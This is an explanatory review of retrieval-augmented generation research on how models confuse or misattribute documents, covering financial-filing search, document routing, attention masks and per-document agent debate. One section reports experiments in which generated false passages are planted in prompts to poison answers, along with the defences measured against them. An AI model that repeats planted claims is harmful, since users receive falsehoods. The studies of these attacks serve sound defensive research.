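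Real filings repeat themselves in this way because companies follow the same list of required sections and reuse much of last year's wording. *FinSAgent* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about filings, warns that rerankers favour passages that are on topic but aren't valid evidence for the question. *HiKEY* (2026) describes the same problem on Wikipedia, where several unrelated articles mention "Apollo". A chunk search can pick the wrong article, and further chunks from that article then reinforce the mistake.

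In *FinRank*, Mansouri, Saad and colleagues (2026) measured how well search systems handle such lookalikes. They wrote 1,185 questions by hand about the annual and quarterly reports of 22 companies, and marked the passages that support each answer. They also chose decoys from elsewhere in the same filing, from the company's other reporting periods and from comparable companies. A system has to find evidence from the intended company, period and disclosure, so Delmere's sentence would be the wrong evidence for a question about Harwick even if both companies had grown by 6%. *FinRank* therefore applies a source-aware check to the search results instead of the answer.

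An embedding model with 7 billion parameters, large for its kind, retrieved only 44.8% of the supporting evidence in its top ten results, a measure called recall. Models with under a billion parameters beat BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, by at most 3.5 percentage points, and one adapted to finance scored 9.7 points below it. In a separate test, the systems had to rank a supporting passage above one other passage, and they were 13.0 to 20.5 points less accurate when the other passage was a decoy than when it was random. Some of the decoys come from the right filing, so this drop doesn't measure wrong-document retrieval alone.

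### Routing the question to a filing

Cheng, Lai and Liu (2026), in *Resolving the Robustness-Precision Trade-off in Financial RAG through Hybrid Document-Routed Retrieval*, compared three ways of searching annual reports.

The first is ordinary chunk search. Its scores are identical to those of a system in a companion paper by Cheng, Lai and colleagues (2026), *Enhancing Financial Report Question-Answering*, so the details are presumably the same too. That system covered the 10-K reports of all the companies in the S&P 500 index, in chunks of 2,500 characters. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, rewrote each question to make it clearer. A keyword search then returned 20 chunks and an embedding search returned 30, and the software merged the two lists by giving each chunk the score

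1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are its ranks in the two lists. A chunk that came first in one list and fourth in the other would score 1/61 + 1/64, or about 0.032, roughly twice as much as a chunk that came first in one list and didn't appear in the other. A reranker then cut the merged list to between five and ten chunks, and GPT-4.1 answered from those. At every stage, a chunk from one company's report competed with chunks from all the others.

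The second method, *semantic file routing*, selects whole reports instead of chunks. A language model reads the question and names the relevant file or files in a fixed format that software can process. The reader model then answers from the full text of those files.

The hybrid method routes the question first and then searches for chunks inside the chosen files. Let C be the set of all chunks, R(q) the files the router picks for question q, and doc(c) the file that chunk c came from. Ordinary chunk search ranks everything in C, while the hybrid ranks only

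{c ∈ C : doc(c) ∈ R(q)}

For the analyst's question, a correct router would pick Harwick's 2024 report. That would exclude Delmere's sentence, and it would no longer matter that Harwick's chunk lacks the company's name.

The test used 1,500 questions from *FinDER* (2025), a set based on real enquiries from finance professionals, who tend to write briefly and use a lot of jargon. In the companion paper, GPT-4.1 graded each answer from 1 to 10 against a reference answer. A 1 meant completely wrong or unrelated, an 8 basically correct, and a 10 fully correct and complete.

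| Method | Mean score | Scored 1 | Scored 8 or more | Scored 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk search | 6.02 | 22.5% | 49.0% | 13.8% |
| File routing | 6.45 | 10.3% | 44.0% | 8.5% |
| Hybrid | 7.54 | 6.4% | 67.7% | 20.1% |

(The 44.0% is from Wizwand's *Financial Question Answering on FinDER Mean*, a web page that collects results on this test.)

File routing more than halved the share of completely wrong answers, but it also produced fewer good ones, probably because the reader had to find a few relevant lines in a report of 100 pages or more. The hybrid did better than both on every measure. *Sustainable Hybrid Document-Routed Retrieval for Financial RAG* (Cheng, Lai and Liu, 2026), a revised version of the paper, reports that the hybrid used 5,000 to 15,000 tokens per question, compared with 50,000 to 200,000 for file routing, which reads whole files.

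The hybrid had about 16 fewer complete failures per 100 questions than chunk search, a 72% reduction. If the two systems differ only in the routing step, most of chunk search's complete failures came from searching all the reports at once. This is indirect evidence of wrong-document retrieval, because the grades don't record which company's report an answer came from. In the companion paper, Cheng and colleagues also list other causes of failure, including two that a router can't do much about, which are information that isn't in any report and questions too vague to point to one, such as "company growth strategy".

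The same model wrote and graded the answers, which may have biased the grades, though that would affect all three methods. GPT-4.1 is also several generations old. A current model might miss less when it reads a whole report, which would improve file routing's results, although file routing would still cost more.

### The right filing and the wrong page

A search confined to the right filing may still miss the page with the answer. Kobeissi and Langlais (2026) studied this problem in *Évaluer la récupération dans les systèmes RAG pour la question-réponse financière*, using 150 questions about 84 documents from FinanceBench, a public test set. They ran the search under increasingly helpful conditions, including one that confined it to the correct filing, as a perfect router would, and another that confined it to the correct pages.

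The table gives results for the top five chunks. The last column covers only the 50 questions that ask for a financial figure, which Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, answered.

| Search | Right filing found | Needed pages found | Right figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard method | 93% | 46% | 19 of 50 |
| Trained page ranker | 95% | 55% | 25 of 50 |
| Confined to the right filing | 100% | 60% | 22 of 50 |
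| Confined to the right pages | 100% | 100% | 35 of 50 |

Limiting the search to the right filing gave only three more correct figures than the best standard method, a difference that could easily be chance, while limiting it to the right pages gave 16 more. In this collection, finding the right page was evidently harder than finding the right filing.

This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, but the two collections differ. There were only 84 documents to choose from, and the passages may have kept more details that identify their source. In the paper's main example, the question names the packaging company Amcor and its 2020 financial year, and the balance sheet containing the answer has Amcor's name and the date in its heading. A search has a good chance of picking the right filing when the passage includes the company and the period. Routing should help most where passages lack these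 details.

The 93% also makes the standard method look better than it is, because a search counted as finding the right filing if just one of its five chunks came from there. The other four could all have come from other companies or years, which might have left the reader with plenty of wrong figures to choose from.

Kobeissi and Langlais's own remedy is the page ranker, an embedding model they trained to match questions with pages. It picks 20 pages from the whole collection, and the chunk search then covers only those. For questions about financial figures, it found 81% of the needed pages, compared with 68% for a search confined to the right filing. On earnings call transcripts, which were rare in its training data, it found 10%, while the best standard method found 36%.

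The training and test sets shared no documents, but they could share companies. A model tested on a company's 2022 report might have trained on its 2021 report, which has nearly the same layout. *Evidence-Unit Fairness and the Limits of Query-Adaptive Sparse-Dense Fusion* (2026), another study of search in financial filings, advises splitting the data by company, because having the same company in both sets makes a weak system look stronger.

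### Filters and labelled chunks

A metadata filter, like the file-name and date filters in OpenAI's service, can narrow a search to the right documents much as a router does, if the software stores the company, document type and period with each chunk. But a company whose financial year ends in December files its 2024 report in early 2025, so filtering for a 2024 filing date would return the report for 2023.

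Developers can also write the metadata into the chunk, so that Harwick's sentence begins "Harwick Foods, annual report, 2024". The search can then match the company's name, and a mistake in the label lowers the chunk's rank without removing it from the results. *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (2025) also tested filtering, but got its biggest gains from embedding metadata with the text. Tables need similar treatment, since a row of figures means little without its heading. *Evidence-Unit Fairness and the Limits of Query-Adaptive Sparse-Dense Fusion* suggests keeping rows and their headings in the same chunk.

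When documents lack tidy metadata, a language model can write labels for them. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, using contracts and privacy policies, which are as repetitive as company filings. They defined *document-level retrieval mismatch* as the share of the top k chunks that come from a document other than the one with the answer. In a collection of 362 non-disclosure agreements, a standard embedding search had a mismatch rate of over 95%. Part of that may be unavoidable, because they tried values of k up to 64, and a short agreement might not fill 64 chunks. The search was still clearly poor at telling the agreements apart.

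To fix this, they had GPT-4o mini summarise each document in about 150 characters, then put the summary at the start of every chunk from that document. This roughly halved the mismatch across the four kinds of legal document they tested, to an average of 19%. One question was whether the electric vehicle company Evelozcity's agreement allowed the other party to develop similar information independently. The standard search returned the heading of another company's agreement, but with a summary that named Evelozcity, the top result was the correct clause.

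Reuter and colleagues also had legal experts design a more detailed summary, which listed features such as the contract's duration and governing law. A lawyer could tell the agreements apart more easily from these summaries, but they didn't improve the search. For the Evelozcity question, the search found the right agreement but returned its opening paragraph, which didn't help. This may be because one vector has to represent both the summary and the chunk, so a dense summary can outweigh the clause.

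A broader comparison of chunking methods, *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026), found a similar pattern. Adding document context to chunks made passages easier to find in a large collection but harder to find within a single document. This makes sense, since a label shared by every chunk in a report can't help a search choose between them. A hybrid system might do best by using labelled chunks, or a separate index of documents, to choose the filing and plain chunks to search inside it. Nobody seems to have tested that combination on filings.

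The benefit of labels also varies by collection. On a set of financial texts and tables, *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (2026) found that summaries written by a language model raised recall in the top five by 2.8 points for embedding search and 2.2 points for combined embedding and keyword search. Adding a reranker to the combined search raised recall by 12.1 points. Reuter and colleagues measured only the search, so their study doesn't show how many wrong answers the summaries would prevent.

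### Wrong routes and questions about several filings

If a router picks Delmere's report for a question about Harwick, the second search can't find the right passage, however well it works. An ordinary chunk search might still find it. The reader may also have no sign of the error, since all its passages come from the same company.

Misrouting seems to have been rare in Cheng and colleagues' test. If every misrouted question received the lowest grade, the router chose the wrong file for at most 6.4% of all questions. Misrouting could matter much more in a messier collection. Suppose the hybrid gives a basically correct answer to 68% of questions when the router is right and to none when it's wrong. With a router that is right 70% of the time, the hybrid would answer about 48% of questions correctly, slightly less than chunk search did in the original test. A developer could reduce the risk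 by having the router select several files when no single file is a clear match, or by falling back on a search of the whole collection.

Comparisons are harder because they need more than one filing. If an analyst asks whether Harwick or Delmere grew faster and the router returns both reports, the search again ranks their chunks together, and all the top results may come from Harwick. Searching each report separately would prevent this. So would dividing the results evenly, as the system in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study of scientists did.

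*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests ordinary search on questions about company filings. The collection has 2,472 filings from 43 companies. A third of its 7,500 questions need a single passage, a third compare companies, and a third follow one company over several years. For 57.6% of the questions comparing companies, search found no evidence on at least one of the companies.

The best search for comparisons had a recall of 9.7% in its top ten results. This is probably the share of all the needed passages that the search found, which would be very low, as a comparison needs 5.6 passages on average. Jiang and colleagues define recall as the share of questions with at least one needed passage in the results, but that share must be at least 9.9%, because the same search ranked a needed passage first for 9.9% of the questions.

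No search method was best for every type of question. On questions about one company over time, keyword search found evidence from the right year 94.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% for embedding search, presumably because a year is an exact string of digits. On questions comparing companies, embedding search found evidence from several companies 23.8% of the time, compared with 10.4% for keyword search, perhaps because companies describe similar matters in different words.

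When given the correct passages, GPT-5 with web search answered 43.6% of the comparison questions fully correctly. With five retrieved passages instead, GPT-5's best score was 10.8%, on a sample limited to questions that needed no more than five. Retrieval therefore caused much of the failure, but even with perfect retrieval GPT-5 would fall well short of the human experts, who scored 82.7%. Some of the remaining errors are misattributions. In one example from the benchmark, a model comparing two companies, Cadiz and Houston, attributed Houston's improved cash position to Cadiz, whose cash had fallen.

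## Blocking attention between documents

A router can keep Delmere's report out of the prompt when a question concerns only Harwick, but a comparison needs both reports. A document mask lets the model encode each report separately even when both are in the prompt. Dekel and colleagues call their version Sparse Document Attention RAG and present it as a defence against false documents.

Many papers study attacks of that kind. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 64 papers mainly about attacks, and 42 of those attacks begin by planting material in the collection. So the best evidence on document masks comes from tests with planted falsehoods, and it is only indirectly relevant to cases where a model mixes up genuine documents.

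### The mask, entry by entry

Call the token that receives information r and the token that supplies it c. The mask lets r attend to c if c is not later in the prompt than r and at least one of these is true:

- c belongs to the instructions at the start of the prompt;
- r belongs to the question or the answer;
- r and c belong to the same document.

Every other pair gets −∞ in the table M. Suppose a prompt consists of a one-token instruction, the dose and result from paper A ("10", "4"), the dose and result from paper B ("40", "11"), and a one-token question. In the table below, a 1 means that the row's token may attend to the column's token.

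| | Instruction | 10 | 4 | 40 | 11 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 (paper A) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (paper A) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 (paper B) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 (paper B) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary causal mask would have four more 1s, where the rows for paper B cross the columns for paper A. Paper A's rows are the same in both masks because paper A comes first.

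The mask applies in every layer and every attention head, so information from paper A can't reach paper B's tokens indirectly. The instruction can't pass it on either, because it comes first and attends to neither paper. Paper A can still affect paper B's encoding only through its length, which shifts paper B's position in the prompt.

The bottom row is all 1s, and each token of the answer adds another row of 1s, so the model can still take its answer from the wrong paper.

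The mask's effect also depends on what counts as a document. Dekel and colleagues used 100-word Wikipedia passages, and their mask separates any two passages, including two from the same article. If chunking puts paper B's title in one passage and its result in another, the mask stops tokens in the result from attending to the title. A developer would have to group each paper's chunks into one block or repeat the title in every chunk.

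### Tests with planted passages

The main experiments used Llama-8B, Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B, three small open models from 2023 and 2024, with 1,000 questions from each of three public question sets. One passage can supply the answer to a question in Natural Questions or TriviaQA, while HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several. Each prompt contained five or ten passages. For each question, GPT-4o generated a wrong answer and passages supporting it, and the researchers put one to three of these passages in the prompt.

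They then measured accuracy, the share of answers containing the correct answer, and attack success, the share containing the planted one. An answer that contains both counts towards both measures. The table shows Llama's results with one planted passage among five.

| Question set | Accuracy, ordinary attention | Accuracy, mask | Attack success, ordinary attention | Attack success, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
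| HotpotQA | 15% | 23% | 68% | 41% |
| TriviaQA | 54% | 69% | 47% | 20% |
| Natural Questions | 33% | 37% | 41% | 17% |

The mask reduced attack success by 40% to 60%, and the other two models also improved. Accuracy rose much less than attack success fell. On Natural Questions, 24 fewer answers in every 100 repeated the planted claim, but only four more were correct (eight more when a language model graded the answers instead of word-matching software). Dekel and colleagues suggest that some answers changed from the planted one to another wrong one, which came from a genuine passage or from the model's memory. If it came from a genuine passage about something else, the model was still using the wrong document.

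Comparing the mask with other defences shows where it works best. Discern&Answer uses a language model to judge which passages are reliable. RAGDefender uses similarities between passages to find and remove suspicious ones before they reach the reader model. The table gives Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA, followed by attack success.

| Defence | 1 planted of 5 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
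| None | 54% / 47% | 57% / 41% | 43% / 62% | 37% / 66% |
| Discern&Answer | 59% / 40% | 62% / 35% | 51% / 52% | 47% / 55% |
| RAGDefender | 49% / 43% | 68% / 22% | 64% / 25% | 67% / 26% |
| Mask | 69% / 20% | 74% / 11% | 45% / 46% | 41% / 49% |
| Mask and RAGDefender | 59% / 25% | 69% / 11% | 60% / 23% | 65% / 18% |

The mask did better than either competing method against a single false passage, but it barely improved accuracy against two or three, where RAGDefender alone did far better. This is to be expected, because the bottom row of the mask still lets the answer attend to every passage, and encoding passages separately does not make them less convincing when several repeat the same falsehood.

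The mask also helped less when the false passage resembled the genuine ones. Dekel and colleagues divided the Natural Questions prompts by how far the planted passage was from the others in the model's vector space. The mask cut the success rate of attacks on Llama from 34% to 8% when the planted passage was distant, and from 39% to 16% when it was close. Two abstracts about the same drug would presumably be close.

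The mask improved accuracy less for a larger model, Llama-70B. With one planted passage among five, it roughly halved attack success on two of the three datasets, but accuracy rose by only one to three points, which could be chance. For Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model that reasons before it answers, the mask cut attack success on HotpotQA from 84% to 44%.

### Does the mask protect the other documents?

The argument for the mask is that ordinary attention lets a false passage corrupt the encoding of the true ones. This can't fully explain the mask's effect, because in the main experiments with one planted passage, that passage came last, next to the question. Under causal attention, the earlier passages can't attend to it, so it couldn't affect their encodings even without the mask.

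The mask must do more than protect the true passages, because it also reduces attack success when the false passage comes last. If protection were the main benefit, the mask should help much more when the false passage comes first. On Natural Questions with ten passages, it reduced Llama's attack success by 23 points whether the false passage came first or last. It reduced Qwen's by 33 points when the false passage came first and by 19 when it came last, so protection may account for part of the effect in Qwen.

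Dekel and colleagues offer more direct evidence from inside Llama. They encoded the passages together under each kind of attention, then hid all but one genuine passage and measured the probability that the model would begin the correct answer. That probability averaged 4.9% with ordinary attention and 6.0% with the mask. Mixing apparently makes a passage's encoding slightly less useful by itself. But under ordinary attention a passage mixes with every passage before it, true or false, so the difference can't be attributed to the planted one.

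### Accuracy when nothing is false

Most prompts contain no planted passages, so a defence that reduces accuracy on ordinary questions may not be worth using. To measure this loss, the team gave each model 1,000 HotpotQA questions with only the passages needed to answer them. The mask lowered accuracy from 78% to 71% for Llama, from 78% to 75% for Qwen and from 79% to 73% for Mistral.

They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 further examples with the mask in place, using a single graphics processor. Accuracy rose to 92%, 79% and 80%, at least as high as with ordinary attention. This comparison favors the mask because the models with ordinary attention were not fine-tuned. Llama's jump to 92% probably comes largely from learning HotpotQA's answer format. A fair test would fine-tune both versions on the same examples, as researchers working on speed have done.

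### Longer prompts and reusable encodings

The mask was in use before it was applied to security. *Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models* (Ratner, Levine and colleagues, 2022) used it to fit more text into models that could take only a few thousand tokens. The method divides the text into windows, stops the windows from attending to one another, and gives every window the same position numbers. Suppose a model has six positions and the question needs two. Three windows of four tokens can all use positions 1 to 4, and the question takes 5 and 6. The model then reads 14 tokens, and each window seems equally close to the question.

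Their test on HotpotQA shows which questions models answer less accurately when the passages are split between windows. Using two models from their company, AI21 Labs, they divided ten passages among five windows and compared the results with those from an ordinary prompt.

| Model | Comparison questions, ordinary | Comparison questions, windows | Bridge questions, ordinary | Bridge questions, windows |
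|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Large | 15.3% | 21.5% | 21.6% | 16.5% |
| J1-Grande | 20.9% | 28.7% | 27.1% | 24.0% |

For a comparison question, such as which of two basketball players has played for more teams, the model can extract one number from each passage independently and compare them at the end. For a bridge question, such as when the singer of Radiohead was born, a passage about Thom Yorke's birth is much easier to use if the model can draw on another passage that identifies him as the singer. The mask blocks attention to that other passage while the model encodes the one about his birth.

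By this reasoning, a mask should be fairly safe for a question like "Did 40 mg of tavoridine work better than 10 mg?" but riskier for "How well did the dose that paper A recommends work in paper B?" *Revisiting Parallel Context Windows* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also found that the method damaged step-by-step reasoning on HotpotQA, where models misunderstood questions and drew false inferences.

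Later work used the mask mainly to save computation. As a model reads a prompt, it stores each token's keys and values in a key-value cache so that later tokens can attend to them. Under ordinary attention, a passage's keys and values depend on everything before it, and ten passages can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so a stored copy is rarely valid for the next prompt. With a document mask, a passage's keys and values don't depend on the other passages, so software can compute them once, before anyone asks a question, and load them whenever the search returns that passage.

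The position still has to be right. Many models record it by rotating each key, so that a pair of its entries (x, y) at position i becomes

(x cos iθ − y sin iθ, x sin iθ + y cos iθ)

where θ is a fixed angle for that pair. Rotations add up. Software can therefore store a passage as if it began at position 0 and, when the passage goes into a prompt at position 500, turn its keys by a further 500θ. Ma, Wang and Lan (2024), in *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling*, combined this step with a mask under which each passage attends only to itself. For a prompt of about 32,000 tokens with a 50-token question, the wait for the first word of the answer fell from 3.6 seconds to 45 milliseconds. That assumes that every passage is already in the cache, and it leaves out the cost of storing them.

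Ma and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, which the security study lacks. They fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data, including 20,000 examples of questions with retrieved passages. They trained one copy with ordinary attention only and the other with both ordinary attention and the mask. On four question sets, including the three that Dekel and colleagues used, the first copy averaged 71.3%. When the mask was imposed on it without further training, its average dropped to 50.0%. The copy trained with the mask averaged 70.0% (averages calculated from the published results for each set). It trailed the first copy by 2.5 points on HotpotQA and 0.7 on TriviaQA.

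Short training therefore recovers nearly all of the loss, though perhaps not all of it on questions that connect several documents. The trained copy also did just as well as the first when it was switched back to ordinary attention. A system could therefore use the mask for a question about one paper and turn it off for a question that links two.

Some engineers prefer to restore part of the missing attention. *SIFT* (2026) describes CacheBlend, which reuses most of the stored values but recomputes about 20% of the tokens, choosing those whose values change most when the model can attend to the other documents. This is sensible for reproducing ordinary attention quickly, but it defeats the purpose of keeping sources apart because it lets documents mix where they affect one another most.

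### Why models need training for the mask

A model trained with ordinary attention has learned to process one continuous text. In *APE*, Yang, Chen and Chen (2025) found two ways in which separately encoded passages differ from such a text.

Language models give a lot of attention to the first token or two of their input, whatever those tokens mean. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Ten passages encoded separately have ten beginnings instead of the usual one, and each draws attention away from the content. Models also attend more to text close to the question. If all the passages share the same position numbers, the model treats them all as close, and its attention spreads more evenly over them instead of concentrating on the relevant words.

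Yang, Chen and Chen correct for this without training. They put the same short prefix before every passage, so the prompt has a single beginning again. They also divide the attention scores for the passages by a temperature T below 1, which sharpens the differences. For example, two tokens that score 2 and 1 have weights of 0.73 and 0.27. With T = 0.5, the scores become 4 and 2, and the weights become 0.88 and 0.12. Because this also changes how much attention the passages receive in total, they raise the passages' combined weight to a power S, also below 1. Developers have to tune T and S by trial and error for each model and task.

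Given the same retrieved passages, this method scored 35.2 on a set of conversational question-answering tests, and ordinary attention scored 36.4. The paper also reports gains over ordinary attention on longer documents, but the method received much more text in that comparison. In an ablation on tasks that used worked examples as the separate texts, the shared prefix helped most. It raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 38% to 50%, and the other two corrections added about three more points.

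The shared prefix may explain why Dekel and colleagues' models lost only three to seven points when the mask was applied without training, while Ma and colleagues' model lost 21. In Dekel and colleagues' security study, every passage can attend to the instructions at the start of the prompt, whereas in Block-Attention each passage can attend only to itself. This is a partial explanation at best, because the two tests also differed in the number of passages and in many other ways.

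A more even spread of attention might also explain the puzzle about planted passages. A false passage next to the question normally benefits from being close, and it would lose some of that advantage if the mask spread attention more evenly. However, Yang, Chen and Chen measured the spread with shared position numbers, while Dekel and colleagues left the positions unchanged, so the explanation may not apply to their results.

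The most recent training method comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation*. They wanted the mask to work on any long text, including books, code and conversations, where nothing marks the boundaries between blocks, so they trained a small model to choose where to cut. On LongBench, a benchmark of long texts, a model already trained with the mask averaged 32.8 with these cuts and 15.3 with cuts at the ends of sentences. Badly placed boundaries can evidently do more harm than the mask itself, which is another reason not to separate chunks that belong to one paper.

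Their training method, block distillation, uses the original model with ordinary attention as a teacher. A copy learns to make the same predictions while some blocks, chosen at random, can't see the others. Training concentrates on the tokens that the mask makes hardest to predict, by giving each token the weight

w = α · max(L_mask − L_full, 0) + β

where L_mask and L_full are the original model's prediction errors with and without the mask. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a token whose error rises from 1 to 3 gets a weight of 0.5, while one that the mask doesn't affect gets 0.1. Four special marker tokens at the start of each block act as attention sinks. After this training, four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters scored within half a point of their originals on LongBench, or better.

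Developers also use document masks when they first train a model, because training software packs unrelated texts into one long sequence. LLaDA2.0, a model that fills in many words at once instead of writing from left to right, was trained with such masks.

### Can a masked model tell which document is which?

Accuracy and attack success don't show whether a model credits its answer to the right document, but one LongBench task comes closer to testing this. The model is given numbered paragraphs, followed by an abstract of one of them, and has to give that paragraph's number. Li and colleagues found that masked models had serious trouble with it. The model that Ma and colleagues had trained scored 12.2 on LongBench's artificial tasks, which include this one, while the original model with ordinary attention scored 65.7. The gap was smaller on questions about several documents, where the scores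 were 34.3 and 42.1.

Li and colleagues call this problem "lost in block head" because the paragraph's number is at the start of its block, where attention behaves most strangely. A paper's title is usually there too. If a mask makes the title hard to read, the model may encode "11 mmHg" perfectly but have more trouble than before linking it to paper B. Block distillation fixed the problem on this benchmark, where Qwen3-4B scored 66.3 with the mask, the same as without it. When the researchers trained it without the special markers, it scored only 52.3.

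A second study suggests that training can teach a masked model to name documents. In *Scalable In-context Ranking with Generative Models*, Gupta, You and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B to read a list of passages under a document mask and give the ID of the one most relevant to a query. Here each ID appears at both the start and the end of its passage. With 50 passages from a set of web searches, the model wrote the right ID first 28.7% of the time, as often as a copy trained with ordinary attention. With 500 passages, the masked model, now choosing by its internal attention scores, was still right 28.7% of the time, while the ordinary one fell to about 26.7%.

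Gupta and colleagues put the query both before and after the passages, and removing the first copy noticeably reduced performance. A passage encoded after the query can't come from a cache shared across queries, so getting reliable source labels may mean giving up some of the speed that caching provides. They also found, in an example from an ordinary model fine-tuned for this task, that most attention in the middle layers already stayed within each document, so a mask may have little mixing to remove there.

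A mask could even cause mix-ups. The experiments on binding suggest that models keep pairs apart partly by numbering them in order of appearance. If a model encodes the two tavoridine abstracts separately, each result is the first in its own text, so "4" and "11" could be assigned the same place in that order. This is speculative, since those experiments used short lists and ordinary attention.

None of these studies counts how often a masked model credits one document's content to another. Planted passages are a poor substitute because a model that repeats a planted claim has read the passage correctly but relied on it when it shouldn't have, whereas in misattribution the model connects true content from paper B to paper A. The ranking and numbering tasks test the link between a document and its label, but they don't also require the model to report a fact. A direct test would put two similar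 papers with invented figures in the same prompt and have the model report the result of one, identified by name. It would then count how often the model gives the other paper's figure with the mask on and off, using models with the same training.

Even if such a test gave good results, only some developers could use the mask, because it requires control over the model's attention. Dekel and colleagues tested only open models for this reason. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can change the table M, but a customer who uses a commercial model through an API normally can't. That customer can still separate the documents by sending each one in its own request.

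## Reading each document separately and combining the answers

A document mask still lets the answer draw on both tavoridine abstracts. A stricter method runs the reader once per document and then combines the results.

The software can then label each result with the document used in that run. The labels matter because a run can still return a figure from the wrong paper. If paper B's chunk has lost its title and the doctor asks about paper A, a reader that receives only that chunk may well reply "11 mmHg". That reply is harmless while it is labelled "paper B", but it becomes a misattribution if the combining step drops the label and presents the figure as paper A's.

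### People who share a name

Early evidence for reading documents separately came from models that handled one document well but several badly. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) has 36,098 questions based on Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list people, places and things with the same name. One question was when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph Grundy from 1929 to 1930. Llama-2-7B treated them as one man, answering that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.

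Lee and colleagues call this a merged answer. When they gave five models only documents that contained a right answer, 19% to 23% of the models' answers were merged (calculated from the published changes). GPT-4's share was 21.0%, which fell to 12.8% when the prompt included two worked examples. GPT-4's answers contained an average of 85.5% of the expected words when it had a single document, and 63.2% when it had several documents and several answers to give.

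Most merged answers are probably vague rather than false. The software counted an answer as merged if it included at least two correct values but gave at least one without the full name of the person it belonged to, as in "Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island, and Ohio". The software would not have detected a swap, such as Felix's dates given to Joseph and Joseph's to Felix, but the researchers found none in the 600 answers they read. Every document in the prompt had its title, which may have helped prevent swaps.

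These models are now old. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, put 1,000 of the questions to three models from around late 2024, with all the documents in one prompt. The models gave every right answer and no wrong one 41% to 54% of the time. This score doesn't count merging as an error, so the answer about Judge Day would pass. There seems to be no published count of merged answers from current models.

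### Agents that debate

Wang and colleagues propose a method called MADAM-RAG, which assigns each document to its own agent, a copy of the same model with a separate prompt. In the first round, an agent receives only the question and its document, and writes a reply. An aggregator, which is another call to the model, reads all the replies and writes a joint answer with an explanation. In later rounds, each agent receives its document again along with the aggregator's text, and can keep or change its reply:

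rᵢ(t) = L(q, dᵢ, y(t−1), e(t−1))

Here rᵢ(t) is agent i's reply in round t, L the model, q the question and dᵢ the agent's document. The aggregator's answer and explanation from the previous round are y(t−1) and e(t−1). The debate ends when no agent changes its reply, or after three rounds.

Suppose the question is when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a third contains a planted date, 1998. The aggregator should report the first two dates, state which person each belongs to, and drop the third.

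The team built a test set for such cases, RAMDocs, with 500 questions adapted from *AmbigDocs*. Questions have an average of 2.2 right answers and 5.5 documents, of which 1.7 are irrelevant or contain a planted error. A response passes only if it includes every right answer and no planted errors. The table also covers FaithEval, an existing set of questions with one right answer and some planted errors.

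| Model and method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, one prompt | 27.3% | 54.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, debate | 43.1% | 58.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, one prompt | 38.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, debate | 57.7% | 52.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, one prompt | 21.0% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, debate | 38.5% | 63.0% | 28.0% |

The debate helped most on FaithEval and least on RAMDocs, which is closest to the mixed results of a real search. Llama's gain on RAMDocs was nine questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. Most of the benefit seems to come from the separate reading and the aggregator rather than the debate, since the later rounds contributed only 5.3 points of Llama's 15.8-point gain on FaithEval.

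Separate agents protect an answer that few documents support. In a test with 200 questions, each with two right answers, one answer had a single supporting document and the other had one to three. As the imbalance grew, accuracy with a single prompt fell by up to 8%, apparently because the model favoured the better-documented answer. Accuracy changed much less with the debate, because the agent with the lone document still reported its contents.

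The method did badly when Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tried it on ordinary questions. GPT-5-mini answered 921 questions from Natural Questions, with ten retrieved passages each. It got 92.0% right with all the passages in one prompt and 56.6% with the debate. For another 41.4%, the debate produced no usable answer, because it offered several without choosing or didn't reach one at all. Only about 2% of its answers were plainly wrong. Korn warns that this version used a different model from the original, and that its agents read one another's raw replies, as in the code that Wang and colleagues published, instead of the aggregator's summary. But the method may also be a poor fit for questions with one valid answer, because it was designed to preserve several.

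### Fixed rules in place of a debate

The replies don't have to be judged by a model. *X-MADAM-RAG* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) uses a model to extract one candidate answer from each document, then uses software to put the candidates into a standard form and group those that match. If there is one group, the software gives that answer. If there are several, it lists them as a conflict, and if there are none, it declines to answer. These rules can't move a value from one document to another, as a model writing a summary might.

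In a test on 300 questions with short Chinese and English passages adapted from RAMDocs, this method answered 96.7% correctly using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The better of two single-prompt methods scored 89.0%. When the model resolved conflicts in place of the rules, the score fell from 96.7% to 86.0%.

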